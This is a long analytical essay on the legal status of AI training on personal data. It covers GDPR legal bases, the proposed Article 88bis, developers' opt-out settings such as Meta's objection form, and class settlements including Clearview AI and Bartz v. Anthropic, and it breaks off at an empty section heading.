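Hamburg is right that a correct answer alone doesn't prove storage. But Wei and colleagues found that invented biographies became easier to recover the more often they appeared in training, which chance doesn't explain. A model could still contain personal data even though single tokens are meaningless, just as a patient's file does even though single letters are meaningless. Nazare and colleagues extracted real email addresses from a Llama model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no language model contains personal data. They needed the text that came before each address, so an authority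 would have to decide whether an attacker is reasonably likely to have it.

Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion didn't store copies of the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics and could reproduce them. The cases involved different technologies and evidence, and neither judgment interprets the GDPR.

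Hamburg's conclusion may still be right in practice for a post that appeared only once, because extraction would probably fail. If nobody can get anything about Nora from the model, it arguably contains no data about her, even if it contains other people's. She would then have nothing to erase from the weights, even though her post influenced them, because the GDPR protects information about people and doesn't give them a claim to every effect of their words.

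### If the training was unlawful

If an authority finds that the developer had no legal basis in 2024, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. If deleting only that part isn't possible, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model. Any order must be proportionate to the infringement and the risks, and the authority can take account of remedies such as retraining. It can order deletion even if Nora hasn't requested it.

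Whether anyone may go on using the model is a separate matter. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios:

| Who uses the model | Does it retain personal data? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that trained it | Yes | Depends on the case; it counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interests for the later use |
| Another company | Yes | Depends on the case; the company should have checked how the developer built the model |
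| Either | No, the developer has anonymized it | None on running the model; authorities can still act on the training |

In the first scenario, the developer has to carry out a new balancing test for using the model, and the authority takes into account that the developer obtained the data unlawfully and that people may not expect further use of their data. The opinion does not say that such use is always unlawful. National law may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

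The company in the second scenario might be a bank that buys a chatbot. It must check whether the training was legal, with a level of scrutiny that depends on the risk, and it can't ignore a ruling by a court or an authority that the training was illegal. When a supplier certifies a high-risk system under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, it declares that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB accepts this declaration as evidence, but not as conclusive proof.

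The third scenario comes closest to a cure, and it doesn't involve permission. If the developer removes all personal data from the model, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even though the training was unlawful. This could reward developers that break the law first and clean up later, but they must do more than assert that the model is anonymous, and authorities can still act on the original training, including by ordering the model's deletion.

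None of the three scenarios includes permission from Nora. Her permission could help the developer in the first one, because the new balancing test concerns present use and she would have said she doesn't mind. But it would cover only her own interests, so the developer would still have to weigh those of everyone else in the dataset.

### The proposed Article 88bis

EU governments want to add a provision on legitimate interests for AI to the GDPR. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, announced their common position on a package of changes to data rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The text of that position, document ST 14756/2026, contains a new Article 88bis.

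The idea came from the European Commission, which proposed the package in November 2025. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the Commission wanted an Article 88c confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests, and a new exception in Article 9 for sensitive data. The governments resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April draft that explicitly rejected the article, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a May 21 compromise text also deleted it. Ireland then took over the Council presidency from Cyprus, and by September a leaked draft included the article again.

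According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the October version allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that legal basis. The right to object applies to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training material may contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

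The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its main objection is that the text presumes that AI companies' interests prevail, even when the data is decades old or concerns people who were never their customers. noyb also argues that the safeguards add no protection, because the articles the text cites would apply anyway. It expects the largest American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

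Whether noyb is right about the presumption depends on how courts read the article. If, as Cornelißen writes, the balancing test survives, the article mainly settles that AI development can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB already accepts. A company could still fail the necessity or balancing test. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), makes the more modest argument, about an earlier draft, that a special rule for AI risks suggesting that large-scale reuse is acceptable. An authority might then find it harder to rule against a developer. That is plausible even if the formal test stays the same.

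noyb is right about the safeguards for processing based on legitimate interests, because Article 21 already provides a right to object there. But if Cornelißen reads the text correctly, it would add a small but real protection, because the right to object would also cover AI processing with other legal bases, such as a contract with the user, where Article 21 generally doesn't apply today.

Teachers' unions objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the September draft had dropped several of the Commission's safeguards, including an exclusion for children and protections for transparency and the right to object. The October text restores a reference to the right to object. In a survey covered by Kitson (2026) in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting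 organizations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The respondents would have to apply the rule, but they come from one industry in one country.

White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes one supporter, Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, who expects the Digital Omnibus to lower compliance costs and help European businesses compete and innovate. Supporters also argue that developers already rely on legitimate interests, and that an explicit rule would spare them years of litigation over whether this is lawful. Some in industry asked for the same test for every technology, because they saw no reason why AI should face conditions that other uses of data don't. The lawyer Lokke Moerel, whose article White cites, thought the Commission's version would create more problems than it solved.

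The EU's data protection supervisors were not persuaded that the GDPR needs such an article. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they advised lawmakers in February 2026 to clarify the balancing test and the right to object, and to require more transparency, if they kept the article.

Article 88bis is not yet law. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. In early October, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Both accounts may be correct, since the German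 objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern the lack of an impact assessment, cookie rules and trade secrets rather than AI training. Another part of the same package, in force since July 2026, postponed deadlines in the AI Act but doesn't change the legal basis for training.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on consent and legitimate interests after leaving the EU. In December 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded that legitimate interests is the only realistic legal basis for training generative AI on scraped data under current practices. It called such scraping a high-risk, invisible activity and warned that developers who tell people too little will struggle to pass the balancing test. It also wanted developers to explain why they couldn't get the data another way, such as by licensing it from publishers who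 had collected it directly.

The ICO is closer to the EDPB than to Hamburg on whether models contain personal data. It holds that a model can embed training data in a retrievable form. In its general guidance, the ICO also tells organizations to choose their legal basis before they start processing personal data, and warns that switching retrospectively is likely to be unfair to the people concerned.

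The United States regulates privacy through state statutes and federal rules for particular sectors, most of which don't require a legal basis for each use of data. The privacy act in California, one of the strictest states, lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. This right doesn't cover a post copied from someone else's website, and the act also excludes much of what people make available to the general public. An amendment in force since 2025 recognizes that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. This settles the dispute over whether models can contain personal data against Hamburg's position, at least for information the act covers.

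The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, comes closest to a rule about late permission. In a 2004 case, it objected when the education company Gateway Learning applied a new privacy policy to data that customers had supplied under the old one. The settlement required customers' express consent for such changes. In February 2024, the commission warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms to permit training on data they already held. In both cases, consent comes after the company collects the data but before it uses them in a new way. The principle helps a chatbot's customers more than it helps Nora, because the developer never promised her anything.

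### What Nora's signature would change

Suppose that the 2024 training was unlawful and that Nora signs the developer's letter in 2026. She can give up her own claim to compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The data protection authority may still investigate and fine the developer, whether or not she complains. The authority may reduce the fine because the developer tried to make amends, but the training remains unlawful.

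Changing its legal basis doesn't solve the developer's problem, either. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB rules out switching retrospectively to legitimate interests when consent proves invalid. A developer that passed the three-part test in 2024 doesn't need Nora's consent, and her consent can't make up for failing it.

Her signature could be a valid basis for keeping and using the model from 2026 on, if the model contains her data. But she would have to be able to withdraw her consent, and the developer would then have to remove her data, retrain the model or stop using it. If the developer can do none of these, she can't effectively withdraw her consent, so it isn't valid under the GDPR. Her answer about future training is easier to honor, since the developer can still leave her post out of the next dataset.

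## What do developers' opt-outs stop?

Developers' opt-outs are usually account settings or objection forms. They work best on text the developer hasn't used yet. The account holder is usually the one who can opt out, but much of the information about a person on the web is in other people's posts.

### Meta's form for European users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case. It first planned to train its AI models on European users' posts in 2024. Kelly and O'Shea recount that it paused that June, after complaints from noyb and talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission. The commission is Meta's lead EU regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland.

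In April 2025, Meta told European users that it would go ahead with training AI on their public posts and comments. Szikszai points out in *How to train AI lawfully?* that some of these were years old. Meta sent the notice through its apps or by email, with a link to an objection form, and gave users one month to object. It excluded private messages and the accounts of people under 18 from the training, which began on May 27.

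Anyone who objected before that date kept their own posts out of training from the start. An objection in June applied only to later training and left models already trained on the posts unchanged. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so it couldn't recall every copy even if it retrained.

A consumer organization from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the plan. The court refused on May 23, 2025, after an expedited review. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and that no milder method would work equally well, since training needs more data than anyone can reliably anonymize. It weighed the competing interests in Meta's favor partly because of the company's safeguards. Meta would use only public posts, had announced its plans in 2024 and would leave out direct identifiers such as names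 and email addresses. Users could also object or make their posts non-public.

The judges treated the opt-out as one reason Meta didn't need consent. That is fair to a user who read the notice and did nothing, but less fair to people who appear in other users' posts, because they can't make those posts private. The court acknowledged that Meta would process data about third parties, including minors, and still allowed the training.

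Tobias Judin, who heads the international section of Norway's data protection authority, described this gap in November 2026 in Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026). He explains that the form covers only what the objector has posted. Suppose Nora, a Facebook user, objects, but 20 friends and relatives have posted publicly about her illness. If one of them has also objected, Meta can still train on the posts of the other 19. Judin concludes that people can hardly ever be sure their data stay out of the training, even if they delete their accounts.

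The form takes about a minute. Users have to log in but can leave the field for reasons empty. According to the Norwegian authority, Meta has stated that it accepts every objection, which is more generous than the GDPR's right to object. Judin still calls Meta's approach controversial. His rule of thumb is that AI training needs consent, but that an opt-out may be enough if the data are less sensitive or the model serves an especially important purpose. A complaint about Meta's practice is pending in Ireland.

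### The new terms of October 2026

In October 2026 Meta announced new commercial terms for business accounts. Cole (2026) reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that the first version let Meta use content from websites connected to an account to develop and train its products. Artists and small businesses were furious. Meta postponed the start from October 30 to November 20, deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. Cole thinks the new wording still leaves Meta plenty of room to use people's content to develop those products.

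Two Instagram users in Europe posted instructions for objecting, and Meta approved their requests by email. Cole, whose accounts are American, tried the same route with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. When she appeared to be in London, her settings included an option to object to the use of her information for Meta AI and a separate one about third parties. She chose the first and got an error message that the form was available only in certain regions. The same happened when she appeared to be in Belgium. Without the VPN, the options didn't appear.

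Cole suspects that access to the form depends on where the user created the account, and has asked Meta to clarify. If she is right, an American who moves to Brussels might not be able to use it, although the GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their nationality.

An approval email also doesn't specify which posts Meta has excluded, or from which model. The form may do little for the artists who were angriest about the new terms, because the right to object covers only personal data. A photograph of a vase on a potter's shop website usually isn't personal data, though her name and portrait are.

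Several Norwegian media companies went to court over the terms instead. They argued that the terms would give Meta the right to copy every article, picture and video they published, including paywalled material. Digi.no reports that a district court barred Meta from introducing the change until the courts make a final ruling on its legality. An objection form could not have blocked the change, because it deals with one person's data at a time.

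### Five other developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have account settings that control whether they train on conversations with their chatbots. Like Meta, LinkedIn and X hold years of their members' posts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The table shows the consumer settings as the companies described them by the end of 2025.

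| Company | Default | Notice and deadline | Who can use the setting | Does it reach existing models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On for personal accounts | Explained in help pages; no deadline | Users, for their chats | No, only new chats |
| Google (Gemini) | On for adults | Explained in the privacy notice; no deadline | Users, for their chats | No, only later activity |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Switched on in advance | Pop-up window; choice due by October 8, 2025 | Users, for their chats | No |
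| LinkedIn (EU) | On | Notifications before training began in November 2025 | Members, for their own data | No |
| X | On | Setting added after the company had begun using posts; no deadline | Account holders, for their posts and chats | No stated effect |

Anthropic came closest to asking users for permission. Until August 2025 it generally didn't train on consumers' chats without their permission. It then showed existing users a window with permission already switched on and required them to choose by a deadline if they wanted to keep using Claude. But users could accept without touching the switch, and under the GDPR a pre-ticked box isn't consent.

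Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promise not to train on their data unless they agree. A company that buys thousands of subscriptions can negotiate, and its lawyers read the contract. The developers can evidently run a service while asking permission first, at least for chats.

The chat settings don't cover scraped data. Nora's forum post isn't a conversation with ChatGPT, so switching off training in her account wouldn't affect it. Google lets website operators use robots.txt to exclude their pages from some of its AI training, but the forum's operator would have to do that. OpenAI accepts privacy requests from people without an account, including requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but blocking an answer can leave the model's weights unchanged.

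LinkedIn's program shows how much a regulator can change before training starts. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), the company told the commission of its plan in March 2025, eight months before training. After the commission raised concerns, LinkedIn narrowed the kinds and years of data it would use, added filters for sensitive material, such as posts about trade unions, and improved its notices. Members can refuse through a switch in their settings or a separate objection form. Even so, the commission wrote that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training. It saw no need for further action at the time, but required LinkedIn to report, within five months of starting, on how well the safeguards worked.

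According to Kelly and O'Shea, X switched on data sharing for European users before it offered an opt-out, so people had no way to refuse in the meantime. Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts that it had processed between May 7 and August 1 of that year. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a new inquiry into X's use of EU users' data for training generative AI.

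### What the British and Irish regulators found

The ICO began supervising the largest AI developers in the UK as a group in 2025. It chose 11 companies by weighing how likely each was to break the law, how much of the British market it held and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that ten of them had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

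The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. They respond to old complaints. Writing for the ICO in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024) said the regulator had found "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* summarizes another of its concerns from that period, that developers often ignored people's requests and built systems that made those requests hard to answer.

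Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (2026) gives two examples of the new commitments. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple will add details about its purposes, safety measures and filters to its documentation. Someone like Nora needs this information, but neither commitment gives her a new way to refuse.

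Greenberg (2026), in *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*, reports that the ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law. It is raising the problem with the government. A regulator can require a clearer opt-out form, but the developer must also be able to carry out the opt-out. A better opt-out also wouldn't settle whether the training is lawful. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, observes that none of the exceptions for sensitive data, such as Nora's account of her dialysis, fits model development neatly.

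*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, covers the regulator's work on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these cases ended with recommendations to the company. The review describes the supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The supervision is meant to influence a product before the company starts processing data.

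Transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervisory decisions, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026). Some companies had reasons they considered legitimate for withholding information. A bank, for instance, may not want criminals to learn how its fraud detection works. That reason seems unlikely to excuse silence about training a chatbot.

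The commission told companies that informing people afterward, however thoroughly, doesn't replace informing them before processing begins. It also criticized notices that are hard to find or appear in features people don't use. Someone who only posts photos on a platform won't see a notice inside its chatbot.

On December 4, 2026, the commission went further and ruled out training models on the private messages that AI agents read. These agents are programs that carry out tasks for users, who can connect them to their email and direct messages. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), some companies that offer agents had planned to train on these messages but have now committed not to. The commission called such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and said it doesn't comply with the GDPR.

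An opt-out could not have solved this problem. If Nora emails her brother about her treatment and he has connected an agent to his inbox, the opt-out setting is in his account, and she probably doesn't know the agent exists. The same is true of a public post he writes about her. For training that remains allowed, the commission reminded people of their right to opt out and encouraged them to read the companies' policies. That leaves each person to find and use a separate setting for every service they use, and it doesn't help people who appear only in other people's accounts.

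### The case for relying on opt-outs

Developers' most practical argument against asking for consent is scale. It is hard to identify people in scraped data, and Szikszai expects that few would agree if asked. The difficulty of identifying people is a good reason not to ask about an old forum post, but it doesn't apply to Meta or LinkedIn, which know who their users are and had to notify them anyway. They could have put yes and no buttons in the same message. Szikszai accepts that consent can be feasible when an organization trains on its own customers' data. If few people would agree, that is a drawback for the developer, but it also suggests that many people aren't willing.

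Another argument is that relying on volunteers could make the model worse. Meta said in 2025 that its AI needed European posts to understand the continent's dialects, local knowledge and humor. A model trained only on volunteers' posts might reflect a narrow group of enthusiasts. This is a serious concern for small languages, which have little text to begin with.

But it's a reason to collect data carefully, and opt-outs are only one way to do that. If 7% of 100 million users agreed, a developer would have 7 million contributors, and it could pay people from missing groups to contribute. It could also test how much worse a model becomes when trained on a smaller, voluntary sample. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the loss would matter.

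Developers also argue that training puts each individual at little risk. The experiments on memorization mostly support this claim for a post that appears once, but the risk is greater for people whose details appear in many places. The ICO has warned that researchers increasingly show how to extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

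Low risk is also an incomplete answer, because harm isn't the only reason to refuse. Nora may not want to help build a commercial product. If one person's posts hardly affect the model, the developer also loses little by leaving them out. The low-risk argument therefore supports letting people opt out without answering questions or giving reasons, as Meta does for a user's own posts, at least as strongly as it supports starting to train without permission.

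Together, these arguments are fairly convincing for text from the open web, whose authors a developer often can't reach, but much less so for a platform that writes to its users and treats no reply as consent.

### Why few people opt out

Developers seldom publish how many people use their training controls, but researchers have measured the use of similar systems. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) studied a program that lets Americans refuse advertising based on their browsing. Only 0.23% of the ads in the study's data went to people who had opted out, although surveys regularly found much wider concern about privacy.

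The wording of the default explains part of such gaps. In an experiment in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether the organizers could contact them about more surveys. About 48% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to be contacted, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box to avoid it. The way the question was set up therefore determined the outcome for roughly half the people. The default probably matters even more for a setting several menus deep than for a minor request on a page everyone had in front of them.

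Publicity can quickly raise the number of opt-outs. In 2021 the British government planned to collect patients' records from family doctors in England, with an opt-out. After newspapers and campaigners drew attention to the plan, more than a million people opted out of sharing their health data in June alone. Many of them could have done so earlier but probably hadn't known there was anything to refuse.

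In 2025, shortly after the AI training began, noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for the training. noyb opposes the practice, and just as Chwang's diner can accept a restaurant she doesn't want, some of the other 93% might not have minded. Still, the result makes it hard to conclude that users who never filled in the opt-out form were generally enthusiastic.

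A small calculation shows how little the number of objections can prove. Suppose that 6 of every 100 users opt out and 94 do nothing. Two very different groups could produce that figure:

- 20 of the 100 would refuse if someone asked them directly, and 30% of those 20 find and use the form. That gives 6 objections, and 14 of the 94 silent users (15%) are unwilling.
- 60 of the 100 would refuse, and only 10% of those 60 find and use the form. That also gives 6 objections, but now 54 of the 94 silent users (57%) are unwilling.

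The developer sees the same 6% either way. It could find out which group it has by asking a random sample of the silent users directly, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model.

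## Do settlements count as consent?

In an American class settlement, a user can lose the right to sue the developer by ignoring a letter about the settlement, though she usually keeps that right if she ignores an opt-out setting. She may receive money, and a judge has to approve the settlement, but neither fact shows that she permits the use of her data.

### How a class settlement works

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Suppose three members of Nora's kidney forum sue a developer in an American federal court for using their posts. They are the class representatives, and the class might be everyone who posted on the forum before 2024. The judge must certify the class, which involves finding that the members' claims have enough in common and that the representatives can protect the others' interests. Nora belongs to the class if she fits the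 definition, even if she has never heard of the case.

If the two sides agree on a settlement, the judge first decides whether it is good enough to put to the class. An administrator then notifies the members by mail, email or advertisement. When the class is seeking money, Nora usually has four choices:

- file a claim for her share of the money;
- opt out, which leaves her unpaid but free to sue on her own;
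- stay in the class and tell the judge what is wrong with the deal;
- do nothing.

If a class member does nothing and the judge approves the settlement, it binds her as if she had signed it. She loses the claims it covers and, where payment requires a form, she gets no money. The law allows this because few people would sue alone over a small loss, and few defendants would pay to end a case that millions of people could start again. These are good reasons to bind people who stay silent, but they apply whether or not those people approve of what the defendant did.

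The judge may approve only a settlement that is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". As Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, explains for the federal appeals court in Chicago, the judge considers whether:

- the representatives and their lawyers represented the class adequately;
- the two sides negotiated at arm's length;
- the relief is adequate, given the risks and delay of a trial, the method of paying people and the lawyers' fees;
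- the deal treats class members equitably relative to each other.

An older list of factors also includes the class members' reaction, which helps the judge decide whether the settlement is a good one. Members who think the defendant behaved terribly can still support a settlement because they might get less at trial.

### Releases, licenses and consent

In return for the payment, class members release the defendant from specified claims. A release can include claims their lawyers never brought, as long as these arise from the same events. Hamilton remarks that most defendants who settle expect "to buy peace" on all such claims. Nora might therefore give up a privacy claim that nobody mentioned in court.

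| | What the person gives | What it usually concerns | Is silence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A promise not to pursue certain claims | Past conduct | Yes, in a class settlement |
| License | Permission to use something on agreed terms, often for a fee | Future use | Normally not |
| Consent | Permission for a particular act | An act that hasn't happened yet | Rarely |

A release is close to the waiver of compensation that Chwang's account of consent relies on. It can also work like a license if it covers future conduct. If Nora could never sue over next year's training, the developer could use her post as though she had licensed it.

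In 2011 a federal judge in New York rejected Google's proposed settlement with authors and publishers, partly because it would have turned a lawsuit about past scanning into permission for a new business. Google could have sold access to out-of-print books unless their owners opted out, so owners who never replied would have been treated as giving permission.

### A stake in Clearview AI

Clearview AI runs a search engine for faces. It copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to calculate numbers describing the geometry of each face. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where Clearview found them. The results can reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. Because Clearview keeps a searchable database, it can find and remove one person's entries far more easily than a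 developer can remove a forum post's influence from a language model.

People in several states sued after The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. The nationwide class covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data is or was in the database. Members from Illinois had the strongest claims because that state's biometric privacy law sets damages at $1,000 for careless violations and $5,000 for reckless or intentional ones.

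Clearview could not afford a large payment, and a first round of talks failed. In 2023 the two sides agreed that the class would take a stake in the company's value instead:

- If Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or found a buyer, the class would receive a payment equal to 23% of the company as of September 2023. Later investment could dilute this stake, as it could the founders'.
- A settlement master, a retired judge acting for the class, could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the final approval. The deadline for that demand was September 30, 2027.
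- Each Illinois member would get ten shares of the proceeds. Members from California, New York and Virginia would get five each, and everyone else one.
- Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

The district court valued the stake at $51.75 million, based on an estimate that Clearview was worth $225 million in January 2024. According to the National Law Review, the lawyers could take up to 39.1% of this, or about $20 million. Clearview would have had to take in about $304 million in the two and a half years between the approval and the deadline for the revenue option to be worth as much as the stake. The district court had not examined Clearview's revenue statements, so it made no finding on what the revenue option was worth.

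None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal. The lead lawyer attributed this to disagreements over strategy with their attorneys, some of whom wanted to stop Clearview's conduct rather than collect money. The lead lawyer then replaced the representatives with four people who did agree. Class members filed 16 objections. Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024) reports that 22 states and the District of Columbia also got permission to oppose the deal. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman nevertheless approved it on March 20, 2025.

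Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that two members of the nationwide class appealed, and that by then 24 states were supporting the objectors. The states mainly complained that Clearview could keep using everyone's face. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that they wanted the company to at least offer the whole nationwide class an opt-out.

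On July 13, 2026, the appeals court vacated the approval, but for a different reason. Every representative who had accepted the deal came from one of the four favored states, and nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share each. The court thought stronger claims might well deserve more money and didn't call the split unfair, but it couldn't tell whether these ratios were right without separate representatives. The case returned to the district court, where the parties may agree on different terms.

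The court did not accept that the settlement had to restrict Clearview's business. Only the Illinois members could rely on Illinois law, and an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except as that law allowed. The nationwide class's claim of unjust enrichment was speculative. Winning further limits would almost certainly have required a trial, which could have bankrupted Clearview before it paid anyone.

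This convincingly explains the class's bargaining position, but people who mainly wanted Clearview to stop would still have given up claims without getting that. The release covered claims that members made or could have made in the case, which appears to leave them free to sue under laws passed later. If the release also prevents challenges under existing law to Clearview's continued use of their photographs, it works much like a license for that use.

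### Compensated or enlisted?

The objectors also opposed the form of payment because it tied class members' recovery to the growth of the business they had sued. They quoted *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025), a law review article that calls such deals "future stakes settlements" and criticizes them for "transforming victims into shareholders". Public Citizen, the advocacy group representing the objectors, argued that the settlement effectively required class members to endorse the activity they had called unlawful.

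Hamilton called these attacks thoughtful but gave them little weight in this case. The objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and their other privacy claims were untested. Clearview's database had also helped solve crimes and clear innocent people, and the court left it to legislatures to weigh these benefits against the risks of surveillance.

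Public Citizen's word "endorse" is too strong. A person who never opened the notice has not endorsed anything, and someone who accepts a payment may think only that it is better than no payment. But a class member who campaigned for a ban on face search would be acting against her own financial interest. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who chose to invest, class members would hold a stake because Clearview copied their photographs.

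Each member's share is probably too small to change many people's views. The lawyers have more at stake, because they would be paid only when the class was and could earn millions more if Clearview prospered. The settlement master would also have a legal duty to get as much as possible for the class. Members would therefore receive an uncertain amount of compensation, while the people acting for them would have a strong interest in Clearview's success.

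Schaack suggests a market in which class members could buy and sell each other's shares. Someone uneasy about profiting from Clearview could then sell her share for immediate cash. This would address her unease about the payment, but her face would stay in the database and another class member would hold her stake.

A New Yorker who refused the settlement would have kept her right to sue, but refusing would not have given her a way to make Clearview stop showing her photographs to the police. The ACLU settlement required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out of its database. Where new privacy laws in other states made it necessary, the company has since extended the opt-out to those states or stopped doing business in them. New York had passed no such law by July 2026.

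### Bartz v. Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerns copyright in books and decided nothing about personal data. If a memoir describes Nora's illness, its author or publisher may be in the class, but Nora isn't. The case is still a useful contrast with Clearview because the class gets a fixed sum and gives up only claims over past conduct.

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Authors sued the company, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, which requires no permission. But he let their claims over the pirated library continue, and the two sides settled that August.

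In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (July 20, 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion payment by Anthropic. The settlement covers 482,460 works, which comes to about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. For many books, the author has to share this with the publisher. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two collections and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them.

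Class members released claims about past "inputs", meaning that Anthropic pirated their books or copied them before a model produced output. They kept any claims about what Claude has produced and about anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. The settlement therefore gives Anthropic no license for future training, though under Alsup's ruling it may not need one if it buys the books.

The settlement leaves Anthropic's models unchanged. Anthropic stated that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. When one objector asked for AI models to be deleted, the court said this was beyond the settlement's scope. Destroying the library of downloaded books is a remedy for the piracy, but it wouldn't remove a book's influence from a model that had trained on it.

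The notice reached far more people than a notice to forum users could. The administrator found copyright owners through official registrations, publishers and book databases, and notices apparently arrived for 99.5% of the works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions estimates that participation in class settlements averages below 10%. Nora's forum post has no registration number, and her old email address may no longer work. A settlement over millions of such posts would have to rely heavily on advertising, and many people would lose claims without knowing they had them.

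Only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time. This doesn't mean that the other owners consented to what Anthropic had done. An author deciding whether to opt out has to compare the settlement's payment of about $3,000 with what she could expect from suing alone. According to the court, the most common award in copyright cases is $750 per work, so she would get less even if she were certain to win that amount. To match the settlement, she would need at least a 2% chance of winning the maximum of $150,000, before paying a lawyer. She could take the $3,000 and still object to the use of her book.

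Class members also had only until February 9, 2026, to refuse by opting out. The judge accepted late requests from Laura Esquivel, a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke, and from her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, who had never received the notice. The judge rejected the other late requests because allowing opt-outs months later would undermine the settlement's finality. One of these came from an entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had mailed three notices. Such finality makes sense for ending a lawsuit, but someone who has consented under the GDPR can withdraw at any time.

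Authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement could still sue Anthropic, and Writer Beware reports that 100 of them did, including Esquivel and Castells. It also describes appeals filed in August 2026 by law firms seeking a share of the fees and by a class member whose objection had failed. Payments still went ahead. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement site announced that the first installment, about 70% of each award, would go out in the week of November 23. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this installment came to $2,203.56 per work.

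### When the state collects the money

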